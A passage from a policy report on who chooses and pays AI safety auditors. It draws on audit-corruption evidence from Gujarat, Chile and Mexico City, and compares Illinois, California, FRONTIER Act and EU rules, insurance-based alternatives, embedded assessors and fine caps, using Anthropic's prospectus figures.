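In Gujarat, New York, Chile and Mexico City, the money or business came from the firm or driver that needed to pass. The rating studies also concern agencies' ordinary paying customers. This research shows that auditors respond to money and future business, which an outside party can also provide, but it does not measure how often outside parties secretly pay for false reports or how much they are willing to offer. Rechecks like those in Gujarat and searches for suspicious patterns like Oliva's could expose a false report without tracing the payment.

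### Where public bodies do the auditing

Governments sometimes avoid these markets by doing the audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, mostly in the United States, in fields including aircraft safety, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, company accounts, medical software and radio devices.

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in industries with a few dominant firms and where audits were more "critical". Stein and colleagues judged how critical an audit was by the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a firm's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government only oversees the auditors.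 The number and variety of devices would make it hard for officials to test them all.

Stein and colleagues describe who does the audits in nine cases, but they don't measure how well the audits work. They assume, based on earlier theory, that audits work better when the type of auditor suits the industry. Nine cases are also too few to show that critical risks cause governments to take over auditing.

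They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. Large jurisdictions such as the US and the EU might need hundreds of staff for this. The number of audits could stay manageable because there are few leading developers.

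The evidence is mixed on whether officials are more reliable than private auditors. Hubbard (1998), cited by Barahona and colleagues, found that state inspectors in California rejected cars more than twice as often as private firms did. But Gujarat introduced private audits because its High Court believed government inspections had failed to enforce pollution standards. An official does not lose a customer by reporting a failure, but may still accept a bribe or hope for a job in the industry.

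### Repeat tests, few firms and changing standards in AI

Some proposed laws would let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, which could recreate the problems of Gujarat's old system. The reforms tested there would need changes to work for AI.

An AI model is in one respect easier to recheck than a factory, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested. Recheckers could test that copy, but a developer that stored one version and sold another would be cheating in the same way as the test centres in Mexico City.

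Agreeing on what to measure is harder in AI audits. Auditors and recheckers in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large difference between their readings suggested misreporting. Two AI auditors may get different results because they used different prompts or tools. A regulator could prescribe the tests in detail, but developers would then find it easier to prepare for them. Plants in Gujarat could prepare too, because they knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days.

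The regulator would also need to know how many times a model had taken a test. Oliva cites a study of cars in Phoenix, Arizona, in which 8% of cars that passed on their first attempt would fail an immediate retest, compared with 32% of cars that had failed once and then passed. An AI model whose answers vary could also pass by luck after several attempts.

Random assignment works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three firms were qualified to test an advanced AI model, an outside party could build a relationship with all of them before the draw. Rotating auditors often would make these relationships harder to maintain, but each new auditor would have to learn how the developer's systems worked. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where such learning is expensive. A longer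 assignment would also give a briber more time to build a relationship with the auditor.

Pay based on accuracy would also need changes for AI auditors. If a regulator paid them only according to how they ranked for accuracy, someone could bribe all of them to make the same false claim without changing the ranking. A fixed standard of accuracy would avoid this. But if the auditor and the recheckers get different results on a new kind of test, the regulator may not know which of them made the mistake.

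AI has so few auditors that it may resemble Chile's small inspection markets more than New York's crowded one. The Chilean results suggest that adding a second certifier could do considerable harm if developers could choose between the two. Having the second certifier recheck the first one's work would avoid that competition and could make a false report harder to buy. It would also be safer than relying on a single certifier that an outside party might bribe.

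Frequent changes to standards would make false reports harder to spot. The cluster of readings just below the pollution limit in Gujarat was visible because many plants faced the same limit. There are few AI developers, and auditors may need new tests as models improve, so a regulator may never have enough comparable results to see such a pattern. It could instead look for signs of false reporting within each audit, such as identical answers in the records of supposedly different models.

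Accurate reports also need consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the study's plants that submitted audits, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report. A developer that could release its model despite a failed audit would have much less reason to make the model safer, even if the auditor was honest.

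## Who chooses and pays the auditor under AI laws and proposals

The main American laws and bills on AI audits leave developers to choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat did before its reform. They differ more over who reads the report, who can disqualify a bad auditor and whether any rule covers payments from third parties.

### Illinois, Congress and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly third-party audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier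 AI*, 2026).

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The developer decides much of what its framework promises, so it can make an audit easier to pass by promising little. The audit provision also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad report. A false report is therefore worth less to a developer in Illinois than in the certificate example, where the developer could not release its model without a certificate.

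A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. In September it was still before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of audit. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own frameworks. Those that spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

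California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, as the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wrote on 29 July that the bill had failed, but was describing an older version. A California State Assembly committee had considered the bill that same month. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill once required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. Legislators dropped that protection and passed the rest in a different form.

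The law that passed takes effect on 1 January and does not require developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. A state agency must set the criteria for recognising IVOs by 2028. A court can consider an audit in a lawsuit, but the audit is not conclusive.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, they must join a public register before selling an audit of the AI controls that state law requires, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

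| Law or bill | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Who receives the report | Who can remove the auditor | Rule that might cover an outside party's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Developer | Developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | Developer, by hiring another the next year | Report must list staff conflicts of interest |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer; the Commerce Department gets an unredacted copy | Developer, by hiring another the next year | Report must list staff conflicts of interest |
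| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer and Commerce Department at the same time | Commerce Department, by revoking the licence | Independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding |
| California SB 813 | Company that wants the assessment | State gets only a yearly report on the IVO's methods and funding changes | State agency, by ending the designation | Criteria on conflicts of interest |
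| California AB 1405 | Audited company | Audited company | State agency, by striking it off the register | Ban on any interest likely to impair independence |

Connecticut has enacted a multi-year pilot scheme. According to Weil, the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. He includes Connecticut's scheme among those in which developers would typically choose and pay the certifier. Because there would be at most five IVOs, an outside party could build a relationship with all of them.

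### What the regulator gets to read

In Illinois, the auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and send the state a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why. The removed material could include the evidence a regulator would need to notice a false report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

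The developer can also forbid the auditor to copy documents, take notes or remove material from its offices. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave an honest auditor without proof of what she saw, and a dishonest auditor could blame them for her lack of evidence. California's AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for ten years, which would make it much easier to recheck an old audit.

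Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that published a report with deletions would have to send the Commerce Department the full version. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to describe any limits on its access in its assessment. It would submit the assessment to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not wait to see the final version before deciding whether to pay for a more favorable one, though it could still try to influence a draft.

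The IVO's conclusion is harder to check than a finding of compliance with a framework, because the bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO could report every test result truthfully and still reach a false conclusion by exaggerating the benefits. The U.S. House of Representatives bill requires each licence applicant to submit its methods in advance, which would at least give the department a plan to compare with the finished assessment.

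### Money from outside parties

The Illinois act bars an audit if the developer or the auditor "has a financial interest in the other party". Read literally, the act could allow an audit when the same investment fund owns a tenth of the developer and a third of the auditor, because neither company has an interest in the other. The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which might rule out such an arrangement. Auditors must also disclose any conflicts of interest among their staff, but an auditor who had taken a secret payment would be very unlikely to disclose it in her own report.

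The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words for its yearly audits. For IVOs it goes further, requiring independence from the whole AI industry. That industry probably includes rival developers and perhaps cloud providers, but it is less clear whether it includes a bank that uses the developer's model or a fund that invests in many kinds of company. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and examine the independence of their own staff and leaders.

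The bill would also require a privately held developer to name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it at any time in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer, the threshold is 50%, so very few investors would be named. The Commerce Department could compare the names with an IVO's sources of funding. That might expose an investor who openly funded both the developer and the IVO, but it would not reveal money sent through an intermediary to one employee.

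AB 1405 has the broadest conflict-of-interest rule. It bars an auditor from doing an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, even if that interest does not involve the audited company. An auditor secretly paid by a cloud provider would break this rule. Members of the public, including the auditor's employees, can report misconduct to the state, and the auditor may not punish employees who do. The agency can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first offer a reasonable chance to correct or contest the problem. Accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead.

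Legislators weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. An early version barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only while the audit is under way. A developer or investor that reliably hired lenient auditors after their audits could use this gap in the way De Chiara and Schwarz's model predicts. The law's wider ban on conflicts of interest might cover an auditor who expected a job during the audit, if someone could prove that expectation.

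All these rules apply to the auditor or the developer. An outside party that paid for a false report might break a general law against bribery or fraud, but it would have no obligations under the audit rules. People harmed by a false report could not sue under the Illinois act, which creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

### Europe and the White House accord

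Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, certain high-risk AI systems need approval from a "notified body", a private assessor that a national authority has recognised. The developer may choose any such body, but the body must be independent of the developer, its competitors, and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. Operators include companies that import, distribute or use the system, so the rule covers a large customer, but it does not obviously cover an investor or a foreign state.

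Under the EU act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This is closer to Gujarat's reformed system because the regulator picks the assessor. The act does not require developers of these models to hire an auditor, but those who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to using independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves. The code allows exceptions, such as when a developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

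In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. One signatory, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers and so has an interest in their growth. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that took part in a false audit might lose its reputation, but neither it nor the person who paid could be fined under the accord alone.

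### Licensing as an answer to capture

The IVO schemes draw on Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, where developers must buy oversight from competing private bodies, and on Dean Ball's proposal for voluntary private governance. Weil notes that Ball compares his proposal to bank supervision, and that Fathom, a non-profit, turned it into model legislation.

Supporters of both rely on the government's power to license the private bodies and revoke the licences of those that are too lenient. Hadfield and Freedman, who runs Fathom, argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that this power separates their proposal from self-regulation. In their version, the government decides which outcomes matter, several IVOs compete for licences to verify each one, and the IVOs rather than the developers design the tests. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading,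 its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. They cite the precedent of US stockbroking, where a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates thousands of firms.

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO's licence to be revoked if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy, and the developer had ignored it. This resembles the vigilant incentives in Bova and colleagues' model, which penalise an auditor for the problems it misses.

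Whether the threat of losing its licence would outweigh a bribe depends on how much the licence is worth to the IVO. If the licence would bring in $40 million in future profit and the government would detect a false assessment 20% of the time, lying would cost the IVO $8 million on average. In the certificate example, the developer and the outside party could together offer up to $100 million, so the licence would have to be worth $500 million to deter the IVO without any other penalty. The government might also hesitate to close one of only a few qualified IVOs, because developers would then have nobody to assess them.

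Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose the most lenient IVO, as bond issuers did with rating agencies. He also doubts that licensing can solve the problem, because a public body able to recognise lenient verification would need technical expertise and the strength to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

Hadfield and Freedman's essay predates Weil's and does not answer this point, but the Gujarat experiment suggests a partial reply. The engineering colleges there rechecked only a fifth of readings, which took far fewer people than auditing every plant. Likewise, a government without the staff to assess every model might still have enough to repeat a few tests chosen at random. The advantage is smaller for AI because there are few leading models and a recheck may require almost as much skill and access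 as the original test. Weil's objection is therefore strongest where a regulator relies on IVOs' reports and never tests a model itself.

The legal benefits of a certificate can make bribery more tempting. Hadfield and Freedman mention an Ohio bill that would create a presumption of reasonable care, like the one California dropped, for developers verified by a licensed IVO. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, and a certificate would reduce this to 20%. The certificate would save whoever pays the damages $50 million on average. If the developer's insurer pays them, it becomes another outside party with a reason to want a false pass.

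### Insurers as auditors

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers judge how dangerous the developers' models are. Insurers would have reason to judge accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they underestimated the danger and lose customers to competitors if they exaggerated it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, which it could do without understanding AI models.

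Weil supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they lost money when buildings burned and needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that the system still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want a reliable mark. A dangerous AI model is more likely to harm people who never chose to use it. He considers car insurance a better comparison. Nearly every US state requires drivers to insure against harm to others, and the insurers fund an institute that rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

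Insurance depends on the state too. Hadfield and Freedman pointed out in their earlier essay that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for which harms. Weil accepts that insurers would have little data at first, but argues that they could charge more where evidence is limited. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses. Developers whose models were hard to evaluate would pay more, giving them a reason to be more open.

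Weil adds that insurance has improved safety in other industries when coverage was compulsory, the insured company still bore part of the loss, and the insurer had enough capital to pay. Cristian Trout, of the AI Underwriting Company, made a similar case based on nuclear power in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He recommended compulsory insurance and capped liability that falls on the developer alone and does not require proof of fault.

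Under the last of these conditions, only the developer can be liable, so a cloud provider that profits from an unsafe model would not have to pay damages and has less reason to avoid bribing the auditor. Sharing liability would give the provider a reason to want an accurate test, but it would also make it harder for insurers to work out who owes what, a difficulty that exclusive liability avoids.

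Neither author expects private insurance alone to deal with the worst disasters. Weil compares their possible cost with that of COVID-19, which he puts at $16 trillion for the United States. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has no more reason than a paid auditor to assess its probability correctly. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, while keeping public oversight of extreme risks. He also suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do. This would give rivals a financial reason to want honest audits of each other.

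### Bribing an insurer

An insurer can collude with a developer when someone else would bear part of the loss. Suppose an unsafe model has a 2% chance of causing an accident with damages of at least $5 billion. If the policy covers $5 billion, an insurer that knowingly approves the model expects to lose $100 million. That equals the joint stake of the developer and the outside party in the certificate example, so they cannot profit by bribing the insurer. If the policy covers only $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose $20 million, so the two could pay it $30 million and keep $70 million.

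The condition is similar to the one for fines:

chance of an accident × insurer's own share of the loss ≥ joint stake

Insurers often pass part of a risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, so the share an insurer keeps matters. If a reinsurer would pay 80% of the claim under the $5 billion policy, the first insurer's expected loss is again only $20 million. The reinsurer would need its own way to check the model. The outside party could have the same effect by secretly promising to refund the insurer's losses. If it kept its word, the promise would cost it, on average, 2% of the amount promised.

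A payment to an insurer is harmless if the insurer would have to pay for all the harm a model could do. Any payment large enough to change the insurer's decision would then also cover the expected damage, as a higher premium would. This reasoning fails for AI catastrophes that no insurer could afford to cover.

Even if an insurer bears a large share of the risk, its employees do not. An outside party might pay one of them to approve a model, or bribe a testing firm, which Weil suggests the insurer could hire. To guard against this, the insurer would need the same rewards, rechecks and second auditors as a regulator. But the insurer loses money from a false pass, which gives it a stronger reason than an ordinary audit firm has to supervise its staff and contractors.

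An insurer wants to know about a model's dangers before an accident, but afterwards it may prefer that nobody finds evidence that the model caused the harm, because that evidence could cost it billions. A regulator investigating an accident should therefore not rely on the insurer's account.

A rival could also pay an insurer to refuse coverage to a safe developer. The insurer might lose only 5 in profit by refusing, so a small bribe could be enough. But the developer could try other insurers, so the rival would have to bribe every company able to write the policy. Competition therefore protects developers from being wrongly failed, although it can also make auditors lenient if they would not pay for the harm.

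### Other ways to pay

Most of the American rules prohibit fees that depend on the result of the audit. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but it may also restrict the rewards that Tirole's theory recommends. The Illinois act restricts only what the developer pays, so the state could in principle reward an auditor for evidence of a violation. SB 813 is broader because it bars an IVO from accepting terms that make "any payment" depend on the results, and a court might apply that to a government reward too. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be easier to defend because it depended on whether a recheck confirmed the report, and an auditor could earn it for correctly reporting either a pass or a failure.

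SB 813 also lets an IVO accept only reasonable market rates from the company it assesses. This could help expose a bribe disguised as a generous fee. However, AI audits are so new that nobody may know the market rate, and the limit doesn't apply to what an outside party pays for other services.

A regulator could collect fees from developers and pay auditors from a common fund. Developers would still bear the cost but could not withhold payment after a bad report. If they paid into the fund according to their size, a small developer would not have to pay the full price of an expensive audit. As in Gujarat, someone other than the developer would also have to choose the auditor, or the auditor would still depend on the developer for repeat business.

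Paying auditors from taxes would end their last financial tie to developers, but their budget would depend on politicians, whom developers and their investors can lobby. Some non-profit evaluators take no fee. They are still not fully independent, as METR's disclosure about free computing shows, because they need access that developers can refuse.

Brundage and colleagues' proposals for standard terms of engagement and financial disclosure could accompany any of these arrangements. But if auditors also had to disclose income from the developer's investors, suppliers and customers, an auditor with many clients in the technology industry might have something to declare in almost every case. The regulator would therefore need to set a limit on such income and choose a different auditor when the limit was exceeded.

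### Auditors who work inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that third-party evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to hosting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic are an early example.

This could solve several problems that outside evaluators have described. An assessor who is there every day does not have to fit her tests into four days before a release. She can see models the company uses internally, follow changes between versions and notice when a safeguard disappears. One bribed employee would also find it harder to show her a specially prepared model, because she could compare it with what everyone else was using.

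An auditor who is close to a developer is easier to influence. She may come to like the people she assesses, depend on them for information and hope to join them. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model implies that knowing the developer well could also make her less reliable when she reports things that others can't verify. A regulator should therefore want her to keep hard evidence, such as complete test records, rather than only give her opinion.

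An assessor's employer may have more at stake than the assessment. Suppose a consulting firm earns a profit of $2 million a year from assessing a developer and $30 million from helping other companies use its products. A critical report that added a 10% chance of losing the second business would cost the firm $3 million on average, more than its profit from the assessment. The firm would therefore have a reason to avoid criticizing the developer even if the developer never threatened it. Accenture's role in promoting Anthropic's products creates a potential conflict of this kind, although there is no evidence that it has affected an assessment.

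The American laws would treat such a relationship differently. Illinois bars a "financial interest" in the other party, which a court might limit to holdings such as shares or loans. California's AB 1405 explicitly mentions business relationships, but prohibits only those that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. It also bars auditors from evaluating their own work, so an embedded assessor who helped design a safeguard could not audit it later. That rule may be hard to follow in practice, because engineers who work beside an assessor every day will naturally ask her how to fix the problems she finds.

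The pledges are voluntary, so a developer could presumably end the arrangement if it became inconvenient. A regulator could make embedded assessors more independent by appointing them, paying them from a common fund and requiring developers to get its consent before removing one. Assessors could send their findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time, as IVOs would under the FRONTIER Act. Replacing assessors every year or two would limit friendships, but it would also lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding them worthwhile.

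An outside party might find an embedded assessor especially worth bribing, because she knows a lot and works in one place for months. If two assessors from different firms worked at each developer and reported separately, the outside party would have to bribe both or risk exposure by the other. But the two would share an office and could learn whether the other intended to keep a corrupt deal. The regulator could preserve the uncertainty that makes such deals fragile by having a third assessor, whom neither of them knew, repeat a few of their tests from outside the company.

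## The market assumptions behind these designs, tested against the AI industry

A third assessor can recheck the work of two others only if a third qualified firm exists and has no ties to the developer's backers. Most of the designs described so far make similar assumptions about the market.

Much of the recent evidence on whether the AI industry meets these assumptions concerns Anthropic, which published a prospectus on 26 October 2026 before a planned public share sale. One company's finances may not be typical, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* calls the filing the clearest view yet of how companies pay for building the most advanced AI.

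### Many developers and many auditors

Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets need enough developers to support several competing private regulators, each with several clients it could lose to a better competitor. Clark and Hadfield warned that this competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a particular kind of AI. Random assignment and Ortner and Chassang's method of adjusting auditors' pay also depend on a large market.

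There are few frontier developers, though the exact number depends on the definition. Five signed the White House accord, along with the chip maker Nvidia. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded eight leading AI companies in December 2025, as Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) note in a revised version of *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*.

Clark and Hadfield expected governments to save effort by supervising perhaps 5 or 10 private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. With eight developers, that saving disappears. If four auditors shared those eight developers equally, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income.

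Competition can also fail in a market with more firms. The US government has approved ten credit rating agencies, but two of them, Moody's and S&P, dominate. After errors damaged its reputation, S&P recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors, according to research by Baghai and Becker that Clark and Hadfield cite.

A count of AI evaluators would overstate how many can work alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, but there is no record that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues caution that this does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation independently.

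Rechecks and second auditors are better suited to such a small market, because they need only two capable evaluators with separate backers.

### Few outside parties, with limited stakes

The rewards and fines described earlier work only if the regulator roughly knows the joint stake and a reward or fine can outweigh it.

Anthropic's largest backers have several interests in it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Both companies also resell Anthropic's Claude models and compete with them, as Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic also gets computing from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival Grok models.

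Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments range from more than $500 billion (Daily Sabah) to roughly $800 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) lists named contracts that total about $637 billion.

These overlapping interests make an outside party's stake hard to estimate. Suppose a cloud company supplies a developer, owns shares in it and competes with it. If the developer received a false pass, the company would gain 30 as a supplier and shareholder but lose 20 as a competitor, for a net gain of only 10. If the company's own competing model grew more important, it might prefer a fail.

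The size of a contract is also a poor guide to the supplier's stake in the audit's outcome. Anthropic says many parts of its computing agreements are non-cancellable or require payment regardless of use. If a model failed its audit, Anthropic would still owe the supplier under such a contract, so the supplier would have a large stake only if the failure threatened Anthropic's ability to pay or reduced its future orders.

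Large customers may have more to lose from a delay. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A regulator could examine five customers and a handful of suppliers individually, but a group that small can also agree on a shared bribe more easily than thousands of small customers.

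Shareholders may have the most to gain from a false pass. Press reports put Anthropic's value at between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Even at the lower figure, if a false pass raised the company's value by only 0.1%, shareholders would gain $1.5 billion. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That limits their formal control over the company but not what they would gain from a rise in its value.

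Once a developer's shares trade publicly, anyone can acquire a financial stake in the result of its audit. Suppose a trader bets $1 billion against the shares and bribes an auditor to report a failure. If the shares fall by 2%, the trader gains $20 million. The regulator could not have included this stake in its estimate, because the trader had no earlier connection with the developer. Financial regulators might notice the trade, but probably only after the false report had come out.

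A stock market listing could also reduce what an AI regulator learns about larger shareholders. If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, Anthropic would come under the bill's weaker ownership-disclosure rule for public companies once it listed as planned, although securities law has its own disclosure requirements.

### Bribes that lose value or are hard to enforce

Tirole's reward can be lower if bribes lose value. If they keep their full value, the reward in the certificate example has to double from $50 million to $100 million. Second auditors are more useful if nobody can enforce a side contract.

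Companies that have large contracts with each other can transfer money at little cost by adjusting the price. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages at least $11 billion a year, even if spread over ten years. A 1% discount on that contract would transfer about $110 million a year, more than the whole joint stake in the certificate example. A supplier could use such a discount to pay a developer for taking part in a false report, which might look like ordinary bargaining.

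Paying the auditor is harder, but computing can be useful to an evaluator that needs it for large tests. Adan and colleagues point out that the developers being tested, or institutions in a few wealthy countries, largely control evaluation infrastructure, which includes computing, model access, test data and funding. They distinguish grants that an evaluator controls for an agreed period from computing credits that the provider can withdraw.

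A cloud provider could use withdrawable credits to enforce a bribe without a contract, renewing them after a favourable report and ending them after an unfavourable one. Firms in De Chiara and Schwarz's model similarly reward lenient experts with jobs.

Adan and colleagues' definition of independence covers this problem because it requires evaluators to be free from undue influence by infrastructure providers as well as developers. A regulator could apply it by giving evaluators computing power from a common fund for a fixed period. The regulator should still assume that bribes keep their full value, since it cannot observe how an outside party would pay.

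### Developers that can pay the fines

Fines work only if those involved can pay them and the law allows them to be large enough. Anthropic could pay a large fine. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion, though the company has promised much larger sums to computing suppliers.

The legal limit on fines is a bigger obstacle. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. (The 7% maximum mentioned earlier applies to prohibited uses of AI.) Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Three per cent of that is about $2 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is about $0.4 billion, so it deters collusion only when the joint stakes are below that amount.

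The $65 billion figure is unaudited and projects recent sales over a whole year. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic left its annualised revenue blank in its prospectus. The EU cap is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which would be much lower than annualised revenue for a company growing this fast.

| Revenue used for the cap | Revenue | Maximum fine at 3% | Joint stake deterred at a 20% chance of getting caught |
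|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | $138 million | $28 million |
| First half of 2026, doubled | $32.6 billion | $977 million | $195 million |
| Reported annualised revenue | $65 billion | $1.95 billion | $390 million |

A fine decided in 2026 would be subject to the cap in the first row, which is too low to deter collusion over even the hypothetical $100 million joint stake in the certificate example. The cap will rise as higher revenue enters the calculation, but even the cap in the last row would deter collusion only over stakes up to about a quarter of the $1.5 billion that shareholders would gain from a 0.1% rise in Anthropic's value.

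These fines apply only to model providers. An investor, supplier or customer who paid for a false report does not face one unless it is also a provider and broke its own obligations. The provider must also have acted intentionally or negligently, so it might avoid a fine if an outside party bribed the auditor without its knowledge.

The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Losing the European market could cost a developer and its backers far more than the fine. But the Commission would have to be willing to take a popular model away from its users, including those who had done nothing wrong.

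An auditor may be unable to pay even a fraction of these sums. In the certificate example, deterring secret bribery by an outside party required a $300 million penalty on the auditor. A small non-profit could not pay that, and insuring it against penalties for its own deliberate fraud would weaken the deterrent.

Developers may not be able to pay for the worst accidents either. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Compulsory insurance would therefore give only limited protection against bribery in such cases.

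### A regulator that knows the costs and keeps its promises

Baron and Myerson's menu requires the regulator to know how likely different costs are. With only eight developers, a regulator has little data to estimate these probabilities, and broad financial accounts help little. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total does not show what a particular safety programme cost.

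The regulator also needs up-to-date estimates of what a false report would be worth. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its revenue a year earlier. If the joint stake in the certificate example grew at the same rate, the fines needed to deter a false report would rise from $500 million to $7 billion. The regulator would have to update its rewards and fines often, or tie them to a measure such as the developer's value.

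Random checks and secret payments also work only if the regulator does what it announced. US aviation shows how hard this can be. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft and relied on spot checks to supervise them. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government report that found one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees but reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

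At that rate, a randomly chosen person's work had about a 2% chance of review. If reviewers recognised 80% of the false reports they checked, fines would have to total about $5.6 billion to deter collusion over a joint stake of $100 million. More inspectors would help only if their managers supported them. A 2012 investigation confirmed complaints by FAA staff that managers had overruled attempts to hold Boeing accountable, including a recommendation to remove one of the company's safety administrators.

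Dependence on auditors can also make a regulator's threats less credible. Clark and Hadfield describe how US financial rules relied so heavily on approved credit ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe. The Securities and Exchange Commission's yearly reports on the agencies did not name the ones that had broken its rules. An AI regulator could keep its threats credible by having a substitute evaluator ready before it needed to suspend one.

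### No unregulated place to go

Fines and audits can drive a developer away if it can earn nearly as much outside the scheme. In the earlier example with a 4% rate of wrongful accusations, the scheme was worth $8 million to an honest developer, so it would accept fines of up to $800 million. If it could earn $5 million by operating elsewhere, joining would be worth only $3 million more, and the highest fine it would accept would fall to $300 million.

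That would still deter a dishonest developer acting alone, which requires a fine of $211 million, but not the developer and outside party acting together, which requires $526 million. An outside party can therefore make a scheme unworkable even when the option of leaving would not do so by itself.

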